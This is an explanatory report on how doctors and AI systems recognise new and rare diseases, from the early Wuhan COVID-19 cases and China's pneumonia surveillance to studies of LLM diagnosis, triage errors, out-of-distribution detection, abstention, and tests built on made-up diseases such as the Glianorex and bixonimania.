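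Xinhua is China's state news agency, and its article celebrates Zhang. She was also recalling her reasoning after she had been proved right. Caixin's *How Early Signs of a SARS-Like Virus Were Spotted, Spread, and Throttled* (2020) confirms that she reported the illness on 27 December, but says she had noticed a growing number of pneumonia patients from the market and doesn't mention the family.

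### What the laboratories found

Doctors at another Wuhan hospital were treating a 65-year-old deliveryman from the same market. Antibiotics and flu drugs had not cleared his pneumonia, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A timeline of COVID-19’s first weeks in Wuhan* (2021). On 24 December, his doctors sent fluid from his lungs to Vision Medicals, a company that identifies infections from their genetic material. By 27 December, the company had worked out most of the virus's genome, and it phoned the hospital to say this was a new coronavirus.

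A flu test can show only whether a patient has flu. Sequencing the genetic material in a sample can reveal a virus that nobody thought to test for, but someone still has to identify it by comparing it with known viruses. A second company, CapitalBio, wrongly reported that another patient had SARS, in effect classifying a new disease as the nearest known one. An expert told Caixin that the company may have used a limited gene database or failed to repeat the test. The two viruses are similar, and *A pneumonia outbreak associated with a new coronavirus of probable bat origin* reports that their genomes are 79.6% identical.

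A third company, BGI, correctly identified a new coronavirus in a sample it received on 26 December. But a source there told Caixin that the company didn't know at the time that many people were ill. Zhang knew that several people had the same illness but not what caused it, so health officials needed information from both Zhang and BGI.

Chinese authorities did not warn the public promptly. Caixin reports that on 1 January a provincial official told one sequencing company to stop testing samples from Wuhan and destroy those it had. Two days later, national authorities banned institutions from publishing information about the disease. Chinese authorities did not publicly confirm that it spread between people until 20 January, more than three weeks after Zhang had reported a probable infection. CapitalBio's mistaken result reached the public sooner because doctors including Li Wenliang had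 shared it privately with colleagues as a warning on 30 December. The authorities punished several of these doctors for spreading rumours.

### When nobody reports an unexplained illness

China set up a system in 2004 to catch new respiratory diseases. It required hospitals to report pneumonia of unknown cause if the patient had a fever above 38°C, signs of pneumonia on a scan or X-ray, certain white blood cell results, and no improvement after three to five days of antimicrobial treatment.

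Xiang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Lessons from an active surveillance pilot*, tested how well this worked at two hospitals over three months in 2016. Of 2,619 patients admitted with acute respiratory infections, 335 met the definition, but the hospitals reported none of them to the national system. In 76% of interviews about these cases, the doctor said they hadn't known the system existed.

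One doctor did raise a case, and it reached the local disease control centre. Staff there found no flu virus and took the case no further. A negative flu test was a poor reason to stop, because a patient with a new disease would also test negative.

The doctors also rarely recorded information that could reveal an outbreak. Only 6% of the records stated whether the patient had been in contact with animals, and 5% whether the patient had been near someone with a similar illness. When the researchers asked the patients directly, about one in five said yes to each question. Some doctors may have asked without writing down the answer, but anyone relying on the records would have missed most of these contacts.

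Reporting every case would not have solved the problem. Of the 311 patients tested, 18 had ordinary seasonal flu. Xiang and colleagues estimate that full reporting would produce hundreds of thousands of cases a year. When China made reporting easier during a bird flu outbreak in 2013, doctors reported 1,118 cases in five weeks, compared with 1,016 in the previous ten years. Laboratories and investigators could not keep up, so the authorities brought back the old procedure.

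### Why a rare disease can go unnamed for years

People with rare diseases often wait years for a diagnosis, even when doctors elsewhere have described their disease in detail. Suppose the young man with porphyria sees a new doctor after each attack. The first doctor diagnoses irritable bowel syndrome, which is reasonable. The next one reads that diagnosis in his notes and treats him for it again. When he becomes anxious and his legs feel weak, he sees a psychiatrist and then a neurologist. Each doctor may find a plausible explanation for one symptom, but none looks for a single disease that explains all of them.

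The delay arises partly because doctors anchor on the diagnosis already in the record and partly because the evidence is split among several people. A doctor who reconsiders the diagnosis would ask what led to it, which findings it doesn't explain and whether treatment ever worked.

Testing everyone for rare diseases at the first visit would cause other errors. In the earlier example, a porphyria test that wrongly flagged 1% of the patients with irritable bowel syndrome would produce about ten false alarms, as many as there are real cases. Testing only those who don't respond to treatment would produce about two. So a doctor may be right to wait before testing, as long as someone notices when treatment fails.

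### The cases doctors missed

Stories of discovery make doctors look better at recognising new diseases than they are. This is survivorship bias, since a doctor who mislabels a new disease usually leaves no story. Investigators later traced US AIDS cases back to 1978, so the Los Angeles patients were not the first. Valenti's *Signs of AIDS Were There Before 1981* includes a recollection of earlier patients whose doctors called the illness an "obscure pneumonia".

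Researchers later tested stored blood samples from a group of about 7,000 gay men in San Francisco and found that 30% already had HIV in 1981. Curran and Jaffe calculate that if the same were true nationally, 200,000 to 300,000 gay men had the virus when the CDC published its report on five patients. People can carry HIV for years without feeling ill, so doctors hadn't missed hundreds of thousands of diagnoses. With a disease like this, even an alert doctor can notice the first patients only long after the infection has spread.

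In Wuhan the delay was shorter. The first known patients entered hospital on 10 December, according to the Los Angeles Times, 17 days before Zhang's report. *Early Surveillance and Public Health Emergency Responses* gives a delay of 20 days, compared with six for the 2013 bird flu outbreak in Shanghai, but it counts from 8 December, when the supposed first patient had a dental problem. He later said his fever began on the 16th.

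False alarms are rarely written up either. For every doctor who correctly suspected a new disease, others probably isolated patients and sent off samples, only to find something ordinary. To estimate fairly how well doctors recognise new diseases, researchers would have to start with every unexplained case, as Xiang and colleagues did, and find out what each patient had. Xiang's team couldn't do the second part because they tested nearly all the patients only for flu, so they would have missed a previously undescribed disease in any of the other 293.

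## How well does AI diagnose rare diseases and unusual forms of common ones?

LLMs can help doctors diagnose rare diseases that they would otherwise miss. In a randomised trial, doctors who used one alongside an internet search diagnosed 49% of cases correctly, compared with 28% for doctors who had only the search. But every patient in the trial had a rare disease, so the result doesn't show how many false alarms the LLM would raise among ordinary patients. The evidence on emergencies that look mild is harder to interpret, because on one small set of them, 2026 models underestimated the urgency in 17% to 50% of answers, depending on how the researchers worded the case and asked for the answer.

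### What a model can learn about rare diseases

Doctors usually call a disease rare if fewer than one person in 2,000 has it. Yang, Huang and colleagues point out in *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025) that more than 10,000 such diseases exist. If a disease affects one person in a million, a family doctor with 2,000 patients has about a 1 in 500 chance of having a patient with it. An LLM can learn from every published description of that disease.

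Patients wait an average of 6.2 years for a rare disease diagnosis, according to Chen, Zhou and colleagues in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026). They trained an LLM called RaDaR on 49,170 published cases and 104,666 invented ones. They needed the invented cases because the published ones covered only 3.5% of diseases that affect fewer than one person in a million.

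To invent a patient, the researchers started from a reference list of the disease's known features. They picked some according to how often each occurs, left some out and swapped in a few from similar diseases. GPT-4o then wrote the case. The invented cases raised coverage of the rarest diseases to 33%, although nearly 2,000 rare diseases still had no case of either kind. Because the method starts from features that doctors have already recorded, it can't teach the model an unusual form of a disease that nobody has described.

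### A randomised trial with 76 doctors

Chen and colleagues then tested whether RaDaR helps doctors. They recruited 84 paediatricians, neurologists and internal medicine doctors from 28 hospitals, and 76 finished. Each doctor read five real cases from Peking Union Medical College Hospital, cut off before the diagnosis or any decisive test. The doctors answered first from their own knowledge and then again with help.

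| | Internet only (40 doctors) | Internet and RaDaR (36 doctors) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without help | 11.5% | 13.3% |
| Correct with help | 28.0% | 49.4% |
| Minutes per case with help | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Share of wrong answers given with high confidence | 27.1% | 65.9% |

The plausible range for the difference in accuracy is 11 to 32 percentage points, so the benefit is unlikely to be due to chance. However, while RaDaR reduced the total number of errors, it increased the number of confident errors, which a doctor would be least likely to question. The last row works out at 39 confident errors in 200 answers without RaDaR (about 20%) and 60 in 180 with it (33%).

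The control group was not allowed to use any LLM, so the trial can't show whether RaDaR is better than a general chatbot. In a separate test on records from the same hospital, RaDaR's list of five diseases included the right one for 66.9% of patients. The figure was about 62% for DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, two general models that anyone can download. The gap of about five points suggests a general model might have given the doctors much of the same help.

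If the trial's cases were typical of that hospital, doctors using RaDaR chose the right disease less often than RaDaR named it. In the Oxford experiment, members of the public also chose the right disease less often than the AI named it.

### Would patients get a diagnosis sooner?

A correct diagnosis is more useful if it comes before doctors suspect the disease. Chen and colleagues studied 113 patients who had made several visits before anyone suspected their rare disease. They gave RaDaR the notes up to each visit and asked for up to ten possible diagnoses. In 61% of patients, RaDaR listed the right disease before the doctors recorded a suspicion, and in 26% it did so at the same visit. In the other 13%, it had not listed the disease by that visit.

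One patient had had fatty overgrowth on the left side of the body for 16 years. Genetic tests on blood had found nothing. At the first visit, RaDaR suggested PIK3CA-related overgrowth spectrum, a group of disorders in which the mutation may be present only in the affected tissue. The doctors considered this diagnosis at the fourth visit, and a biopsy of the affected tissue later supported it.

On average, RaDaR was 1.9 months ahead of the first recorded suspicion, which came 46 months after the patients' first symptoms. That lead is about 4% of the delay. Forty of those months passed before the patients reached the hospitals in the study, so using RaDaR earlier might save more time, but the researchers didn't have the records to test that.

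The comparison also favours RaDaR because it could name ten diseases at every visit, while a doctor may consider a disease without writing it down. Nobody acted on RaDaR's suggestions, so the study can't show how many unnecessary tests the wrong ones would have caused.

### Nine doctors who read the same records twice

Yang and colleagues tested a larger model, RareSeek-R1, with nine doctors. The doctors diagnosed 110 patients from their records, without reference books or other help. Two weeks later, they reread the records along with RareSeek-R1's reasoning. For this test, the model could also look up links between genes, symptoms and diseases in a database.

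| | First choice correct, without help | First choice correct, with RareSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Junior doctors | 37.6% | 54.5% |
| Mid-level doctors | 47.9% | 59.7% |
| Senior doctors | 57.6% | 67.0% |
| RareSeek-R1 alone | 58.2% | |

Junior doctors improved most, but even with the model's help they did slightly worse than the model alone, so they must have rejected some of its correct answers. Senior doctors with the model's help did better than either the model or senior doctors alone, so they probably corrected some of its mistakes.

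This design is weaker than the RaDaR trial's because no group read the records a second time without the model. In that trial, the control group's accuracy rose from 11.5% to 28% with a second attempt and an internet search, so part of the improvement here could come from rereading the records. The records also covered only 12 diseases.

### Full records and lists of symptoms

Older programs for rare diseases compare a list of standard terms describing the patient, such as "seizure" or "short stature", with the known features of each disease. Other software first converts the patient's record into that list. DeepRare, a newer system that coordinates several LLM agents, also relies on such terms and can add genetic data.

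Chen and colleagues ran DeepRare on records from three hospitals and found it much less accurate than RaDaR. The table shows how often each system's top five diagnoses included the right disease, along with RaDaR's results when it received only the list of terms.

| Hospital | RaDaR, full record | RaDaR, terms only | DeepRare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peking Union | 66.9% | 35.1% | 32.2% |
| Xuanwu | 72.6% | 28.6% | 37.1% |
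| Xijing | 84.1% | 55.6% | 63.0% |

When given only the terms, RaDaR did worse than DeepRare at two of the three hospitals, so its advantage seems to come mostly from reading the full record. A rival's developers ran the test, and DeepRare was missing one of its usual tools and part of its library of similar cases, so these figures are a poor guide to how well the complete DeepRare system works.

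RareSeek-R1 also depends on the full text. Its first choice was correct for 68.4% of patients when it was given the whole record and 19.2% when it was given only the terms. At hospitals that had supplied none of its training data, it was correct for 71.9% of 283 patients, compared with 57.8% for GPT-5.

### Why the models did badly on 145 American patients

These results help explain the much less favourable findings of *MIMIC-RD* (Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues, 2026). *MIMIC-RD* used discharge notes from MIMIC-IV, the Boston database behind the EarlyDx study. An LLM searched the notes of 1,000 sampled patients for rare diseases, and four medical students checked what it found. For 145 patients, at least three of the students agreed that a rare disease was present.

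The researchers then gave five open models each patient's symptoms and findings and asked for the ten most likely rare diseases. The best model, Llama 3.3, listed the correct disease for 40% of patients and ranked it first for 20%. The other models listed it for between 23% and 38%. A version of Llama with extra medical training did worse than Llama 3.3, so specialised training doesn't always help.

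The models received lists of terms, a format that had also sharply reduced the accuracy of RaDaR and RareSeek-R1. The lists averaged 128 terms per patient. Patients needed only to have a rare disease to be included, even if it was not the reason for their hospital stay. If a woman with a rare muscle disorder came in with pneumonia, most of her list could describe the pneumonia. The study did not test doctors on the same task, and its models date from 2025 or earlier. It shows that these models were poor at finding a rare disease in a long list, which is harder than the task doctors faced in the RaDaR trial.

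In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Rare Disease Diagnosis*, Gupta, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 176 episodes of the medical drama *House M.D.* Accuracy was also low, ranging from 16% to 39%. The test is weak evidence about real patients. The plots are fictional and came from a fan website, each model rewrote them as medical cases before diagnosing them, and no doctor checked the results. Three of the four models were small or fast versions, and all are now old.

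### What the full record gives away

A full record helps partly because it contains the work of earlier doctors. Yang and colleagues found that a median of 23% of the clues RareSeek-R1 used in its correct diagnoses had no standard symptom term. One example is treatment with sildenafil, a drug whose uses include treating high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs. A model that suggests this disorder because the patient takes sildenafil may be repeating a doctor's conclusion.

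Another result raises the same concern. RareSeek-R1's first choice was correct for 47.5% of patients when it saw only the chief complaint, usually a line such as "stomach pain for three days", and for 46.3% when it saw everything except the chief complaint. One line shouldn't normally identify a rare disease that often. Perhaps some complaints mentioned an earlier diagnosis or test result, or a few diseases were so common at these hospitals that the model could guess them.

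RaDaR also did better when cases included test results. Its top five suggestions contained the right disease in 42.5% of published cases that stopped before any specific test and 70.3% of those that stopped just before the diagnosis.

Wang, Yang and Guo (2026), in *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern when they compared chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a common lung disease, with relapsing polychondritis, a rare disease in which the immune system attacks cartilage in places such as the ears, nose and windpipe. Four Chinese models from 2025 diagnosed the lung disease correctly in 82% to 93% of cases, whether or not they had the examination and test results. For the cartilage disease, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 32% to 71% with those results, and Doubao 1.5's from 36% to 79%.

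Because the study included only one disease of each kind, the effect of rarity can't be separated from the effects of other differences between the diseases. Relapsing polychondritis, for example, affects several organs, which makes its symptoms harder to connect. The models also tended to overlook negative results that ruled out their first suggestion, a mistake that doctors make too.

The lower figures apply to patients early in the search for a diagnosis. The young man with porphyria may have only stomach pain in his notes, because nobody has ordered the urine test. An AI would be useful if it suggested the test, but would add little if it recognised porphyria only after seeing the result.

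### The missing patients with common diseases

None of these rare-disease studies measured how often a system suggests a rare disease for someone who doesn't have one. RaDaR's trial and hospital tests included only people with rare diseases, and *MIMIC-RD* asked its models only for rare diseases.

In the earlier example, 10 of 1,000 patients with repeated stomach pain had porphyria. If an AI listed porphyria for 70% of those who had it and 10% of those who didn't (invented figures), it would list it for 7 patients with the disease and 99 without. About 7% of its porphyria suggestions would then be right, which could still justify a cheap urine test, but perhaps not an expensive scan or a biopsy. If it listed porphyria for only 1% of patients without it, about 41% of those suggestions would be right. Doctors need to know how often an AI lists a disease for patients who don't have it before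 they can decide how seriously to take its suggestion.

The EarlyDx study found many false alarms about dangerous conditions, which suggests that the false alarm rate for rare diseases could be high. But most of those conditions were common, so this evidence is indirect.

### Emergencies that look mild

A common disease can also be hard to recognise, especially before it becomes severe. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 33 of ChatGPT Health's 64 answers about unambiguous emergencies (52%) were not urgent enough. All 64 concerned either an asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis. The researchers wrote each case with and without test results, then varied details such as the patient's race and whether a friend had played down the symptoms.

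| | With test results | Symptoms only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 not urgent enough | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

The man with asthma was still wheezing after using his inhaler four times. In the version with test results, his blood also contained slightly too much carbon dioxide, an early sign that he wasn't breathing out enough of it. ChatGPT Health identified the sign but discounted it, partly because he could still speak in full sentences. It made all its ketoacidosis errors when it had test results, and in one it called normal potassium and creatinine levels reassuring.

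The researchers also tested ChatGPT Health on textbook cases of stroke, meningitis, aortic dissection and anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. None of the 128 answers underestimated the urgency. ChatGPT Health therefore recognised emergencies with dramatic symptoms but often missed those that were still developing. None of the cases tested was strictly atypical, such as a heart attack felt only as nausea, so the study can't show how it would handle those.

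A relative's or friend's opinion could also affect the advice in borderline cases, where two levels of urgency were acceptable. The recommendation changed in 13.3% of answers with such an opinion and in 3.3% without one. Most of the changed answers were still within the acceptable range.

### How the answer format changes the result

In a triage evaluation, ChatGPT Health couldn't ask questions and had to choose one of four letters, which stood for staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department now. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that these rules caused part of its failure rate. They gave the same four emergency cases to six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in four formats.

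| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter with explanation | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten in a patient's style | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten in a patient's style | One letter | 21% |

Two other LLMs assigned a letter to each free-text answer. They put every answer to the rewritten cases that they scored as not urgent enough in the 24-to-48-hour category. Many of these answers recommended same-day care, but the scale has no letter for that. For ketoacidosis without test results, a typical answer was that the patient should check their blood sugar and ketones (acids that build up in the condition) immediately, and go to the emergency department if levels were high or they couldn't check.

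That advice is reasonable for someone who has a meter and follows it, but riskier for someone who reads "get seen today" and misses the rest. Users in the Oxford experiment often overlooked important parts of a reply. Testing the advice properly would require a patient who answers the model's questions and then decides what to do.

The reply casts doubt on the 52% figure but doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested other models because the service wasn't available in their region. The models also gave a new answer in each format, so the researchers can't tell how much of the difference came from the advice and how much from the scoring. An earlier version of their paper claimed that natural conversation rescues the models' performance, but they dropped that general claim after the larger experiment.

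Doctors also disagree about the asthma case. A physician who reviewed some of the answers didn't think the man necessarily had to go to the emergency department at once, although three physicians had set that standard in the original study. Since asthma accounted for 28 of ChatGPT Health's 33 errors, the reported error rate would fall sharply if the reviewer were right.

Newer models still make some of these errors. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three of them on questions about breathing problems. Each model gave 50 answers on high-risk cases. ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency in four, Gemini 3.5 Flash in eight and Grok 4.1 in eleven. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots underestimated 23 emergencies and reported high confidence every time. They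 reported high confidence in 95.6% of all their ratings, so users couldn't have used confidence to spot the errors.

### Do the models reason or match patterns?

A model could reach a correct diagnosis by working out what explains the findings or by matching the case to similar text in its training data. Doctors use both methods, and matching usually works. The difference matters when a patient seems to have one disease but has another.

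The *Science* study compared o1-preview's performance on cases published before and after its training data ended. If the model had only memorised published answers, it should have done much worse on the newer cases, but the difference was not significant. RaDaR's results on unpublished hospital records also suggest that memorised cases aren't the main explanation for these systems' performance.

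But the comparison had only 143 cases. Even if they had been split evenly, a difference of up to about 13 percentage points could have been due to chance. A new case can also closely resemble hundreds of old ones. The test can therefore rule out heavy reliance on memorised answers, but not on familiar patterns.

In another test, researchers replace the correct answer to a multiple-choice question with "none of the other answers". For example, a question might describe an aortic dissection and offer dissection, heart attack, pulmonary embolism and acid reflux. When "dissection" is replaced, a model that has worked out the diagnosis should choose the new option, but one that merely picks the option most like the case may choose heart attack.

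But a wrong choice could have other causes. "None of the other answers" is rarely correct in exams, so a model may have learned to avoid it. A model can also judge a case correctly but choose the wrong option because of the answer format. In another experiment by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, GPT-5.2 chose the letter for emergency care for an asthma attack in only 4 of 25 attempts, but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it answered in its own words. To separate these causes, researchers would need to replace a wrong option with "None of the other answers" in other questions, and give both versions to doctors.

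In *MIMIC-RD*, Eiz AlDin and colleagues found that the models succeeded mainly when the patient had many of the features documented for the disease. Patients whose diseases the models missed usually had at least one documented feature, but fewer overall. Both pattern matching and perfect reasoning would produce this result. Suppose a rare disease has prior odds of 1 to 99 and three independent features, each with a likelihood ratio of 9. A patient with all three has an 88% chance of having the disease. If the doctor knows about only one of them, the chance is 8%, and even a perfect reasoner would rank another diagnosis first.

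RareSeek-R1 depended much less on documented features when it had the full record. Its top five diagnoses included the right disease for 79% of patients with at most one such feature and 84% of those with more than four, compared with 40% and 73% when it had only the documented features. The model clearly used other information in the record. It may have reasoned from scans and the course of the illness, but it may also have used clues left by doctors. The hospitals that supplied the records had also supplied part of its training data.

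A more direct test is to change a fact that shouldn't matter. The researchers who tested ChatGPT Health described a 27-year-old man who had thought about taking a lot of pills. Without blood results, all 16 responses displayed a banner with a crisis line. When the researchers added normal blood results, which don't make suicidal thoughts less dangerous, none of the 16 responses displayed it. Separate safety software may control the banner, so this could be a fault in the product and not in the LLM's reasoning, but either way the patient doesn't see the banner.

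## Can an AI system tell that a case lies outside what it knows?

AI systems flag some cases outside their knowledge but miss many others. A classifier with a fixed list of diagnoses usually picks the nearest match, and a common safeguard lets confident wrong answers through. LLMs can answer that nothing fits, and newer ones do so more often. In a 2026 test, GPT-5.5 still missed about a third of the exam questions that had no correct option. Nobody seems to have tested a current system on patients with a disease that appeared after its training.

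### Why a fixed list hides a poor fit

A classifier with two labels, A and B, has to divide 100% of the probability between them. Suppose that 70% of patients with a certain complaint have disease A, 29% have disease B and 1% have something else. A new patient has findings that occur in 1 in 1,000 people with A and 2 in 1,000 with B. Bayes' rule multiplies each disease's prior (its share of patients) by its likelihood (how often the findings occur in people with that disease), then divides each result by the total.

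| | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Result with A and B only | Result with all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease A | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.00070 | 55% | 31% |
| Disease B | 0.29 | 0.002 | 0.00058 | 45% | 25% |
| None of these | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.00100 | | 44% |

A is the most likely diagnosis when the two diseases are the only options. If "none of these" is added as a third option, it becomes more likely than A because the findings are so rare in both diseases.

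The two-label answer doesn't show how well the patient fits either disease. If the findings were 100 times as common in both diseases, A would still get 55% and B 45%, because each score is divided by the total. Most neural networks also do this in their final step, so a patient who fits neither disease can get the same answer as one who fits both well.

A "none of these" option is easy to add, but its likelihood is hard to estimate because nobody has examples of patients with an unknown disease. The 0.10 in the table is a guess. Changing it to 0.01 gives "none of these" a probability of 7%, and changing it to 0.50 gives 80%. The guess of 0.10 may also be too high, because an unknown disease could cause almost any set of findings. The probabilities of all possible sets must add up to 1, so at most ten sets could have a probability of 0.10 each.

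Developers can add an "other" label to a classifier and train it on patients whose diseases are not on the classifier's list of diagnoses. The classifier learns to recognize those diseases, but a new disease may resemble none of them.

### Measuring how undecided a classifier is

Researchers call a case unlike the training cases out-of-distribution. One way to look for such cases is to measure how undecided the classifier is, using a quantity called entropy. If one of two labels gets probability *p*, the entropy in bits is:

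*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

Entropy is 1 when the two labels get 50% each and 0 when one label gets 100%. The developers choose a threshold, and the software flags every case whose entropy is above it.

In *Domain-Adaptive Diagnosis of Lewy Body Disease with Transferability Aware Transformer*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this on Lewy body disease, a common cause of dementia. Their classifier used maps of brain connections made from MRI scans and had only two labels, normal cognition and mild cognitive impairment. The labelled scans came from 431 people in a public Alzheimer's database. The researchers tested the classifier on 106 other people, 77 of whom had Lewy body disease, and counted every scan above the entropy threshold as Lewy body disease.

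The second column of the table follows from the entropy formula.

| Threshold | Flags a scan if its top label gets less than | Lewy body disease flagged | Normal cognition correct | Mild impairment correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 76% | 14.5% | 66.7% | 88.9% |
| 0.7 | 81% | 54.1% | 47.8% | 77.7% |

Suppose the classifier labels a patient with Lewy body disease "normal" with 90% confidence. The entropy is 0.47, well below both thresholds, so the patient goes home with a normal result. At the higher threshold, about 85% of the Lewy body patients received one of the two wrong labels. The lower threshold caught more than half of them, but the classifier then correctly labeled fewer than half of the people with normal cognition. The figures for mild impairment come from only six people and are very uncertain.

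A disease absent from the training data would probably be harder to detect. Yu and colleagues included the Lewy body scans in the training data, without labels, so the classifier had already adapted to them. Entropy also measures how uncertain the classifier is about which of the two labels to choose, not whether either one fits. A scan from a healthy person on the border of mild impairment could also produce high entropy, and the software would report Lewy body disease.

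### Distance from familiar cases

Another method measures how far a case is from the training cases. A neural network converts each scan into a long list of numbers before it picks a label, and software can compare that list with the lists for the training scans. If none of them is close, the software flags the new scan. This can catch a confident wrong answer, because a scan can be unlike everything in the training data and still fall clearly on one side of the network's boundary between two diagnoses.

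Measuring a case's distance from the training cases can also mislead. A scan from an unfamiliar machine may be far from the training cases even if the patient has an ordinary disease. A network trained to separate one known disease from another may also discard the one feature that distinguishes a new disease, which would place a patient with the new disease in the middle of a familiar group.

*Generalized Biomedicine Discovery* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with medical images. Most of an image shows normal anatomy, so a small abnormality barely changes the numbers the network computes from it. The software estimates the typical content of each image, removes it, and gives more weight to the parts of the image that have the most left over.

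The software is meant to sort unfamiliar cases into separate groups as well as flag them, because a single "unknown" label would put several new diseases together. The tests used four collections of images, from endoscopy, tissue samples, blood cells and skin lesions. In each collection, the software received labelled images from some classes, plus a mixture of unlabelled images from those classes and from hidden ones. Averaged over the four collections, its most accurate version put 53% to 56% of the images from hidden classes in the right group, compared with 76% to 84% of the images from known classes. When the hidden classes were close relatives of known skin lesions, it grouped only 21% of the hidden-class images correctly.

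The researchers also gave the software the number of hidden classes, which a hospital couldn't provide. Doctors had already named and labelled all of these classes, which may make some of them easier to separate. The method needs a collection of images, so it couldn't identify a new disease from the first patient.

### When should an LLM decline to answer?

An LLM isn't limited to a fixed list of diagnoses, so it can write that a case fits no known disease. Whether it does so when it should depends partly on its calibration, which is how well its confidence matches its accuracy. A calibrated model is right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence.

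Developers can use calibration to decide when the model should abstain, meaning decline to give a diagnosis. Suppose a wrong diagnosis does four times as much harm as a right one does good. If the model is right with probability *p*, answering does more good than harm only if *p* is greater than 4(1 − *p*), or above 80%. Many medical exams give no marks for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses will score higher than one that abstains.

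A well-calibrated model can still misdiagnose every patient who has a new disease. If it gives 1,000 diagnoses with 95% confidence and 950 are right, its calibration is perfect. But if five of those 1,000 patients have a new disease, all five could be among the 50 errors.

*Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) applies conformal prediction, which produces a list of answers instead of one, to medical exam questions. Suppose developers have 99 solved cases, and in 90 of them the model gave the right diagnosis a probability of at least 15%. For each new patient, the software then lists every diagnosis that gets at least 15%, and a long list is a reason to abstain. If new patients resemble the solved cases, the list will contain the right diagnosis about 90% of the time.

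In the earlier example, the chest pain classifier's list would contain coronary syndrome (67%) and pulmonary embolism (24%), but not the man's torn aorta. The 90% guarantee doesn't apply to him because the solved cases included nobody like him.

*Knowing When to Abstain* also removes important details from some questions and adds an explicit option to abstain, to test whether a model chooses that option when it has too little information. In a clinic, a doctor could get the missing details by asking the patient another question or ordering a test, but neither would help a system name a disease that nobody has described.

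### Exam questions with no right answer

MetaMedQA, a test published in *Nature Communications* in 2025, includes medical questions with no correct option and others that can't be answered from the information given. *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, a later paper by the test's developers (Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues, 2025), reports that models struggled to recognise both kinds.

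A newer model does better. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) gave all 1,373 questions to GPT-5.5 and GPT-4.1-nano, a small model from 2025.

| | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Average confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| Recognised that the correct option was missing | 19.1% | 67.8% |
| Recognised that a question had no known answer | 25.9% | 56.2% |
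| Chance that a right answer gets more confidence than a wrong one | 58% | 82% |

GPT-5.5's confidence was much closer to its accuracy, and it separated right answers from wrong ones more reliably. But its average confidence in wrong answers was still high, and it failed to recognise almost half of the unanswerable questions. The two models differ in size as well as age, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from newer training methods.

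Recognising that an option is missing is also easier than recognising a new disease. In the replaced-answer test, a model can work out the diagnosis and see that it isn't among the options, but with a new disease it has no diagnosis to look for.

### An exam about an organ that doesn't exist

Griot and colleagues also tested models on the Glianorex, an organ that a physician made up, with its own hormones, diseases and diagnostic tests. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet expanded the physician's notes into textbooks and wrote 488 four-option questions from them. The researchers translated the questions into French and gave both versions to a range of LLMs, without the textbooks.

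The models averaged 63.8%. Two physicians who answered 100 of the English questions scored 27% each, about what they would get by guessing.

Clues in the answer options are part of the explanation. DeepSeek-V3 got 70.1% of the full questions right, and 46.5% when the researchers showed it only the four options. Its written reasoning included exam tips, for example that very specific answers are often correct. In other answers, it applied facts about real autoimmune diseases to an invented one, or made up facts about which scan was best. In one explanation, it correctly described the disease as fictional but still chose an answer.

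The exam had no option to abstain, so it can't show whether the models would have declined to answer. LLMs also wrote the questions, and may have phrased the correct options in a way that other LLMs tend to pick. Griot and colleagues used two different models to write the questions and doubt that this phrasing explains the whole gap between models and doctors. Even if it explains part of the gap, a high exam score is poor evidence that a model would recognise that a disease is unfamiliar, since these models scored well on diseases they could not have learned about.

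### An eye disease that doesn't exist

Chatbots have also described an invented disease to the public as real. In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg and her team made up bixonimania, which supposedly causes sore eyes and discoloured eyelids in people who spend too long at screens. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that the team put out two blog posts and two preprints, papers that other scientists haven't reviewed. The papers thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and at least one stated that the paper itself was entirely made up.

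In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot nevertheless called bixonimania a "relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light. Perplexity, an AI search service, gave the condition's prevalence as one person in 90,000, according to Clubic's *ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini ou Perplexity, ces IA ont toutes été piégées*. Researchers in India also cited one of the fake papers, and the journal *Cureus* retracted their article in March 2026.

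Some of these answers came from asking about bixonimania by name. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says that when she described only symptoms, the chatbots first suggested common problems such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They named bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen and blue-light glasses. A person with red eyelids was therefore unlikely to get this diagnosis right away.

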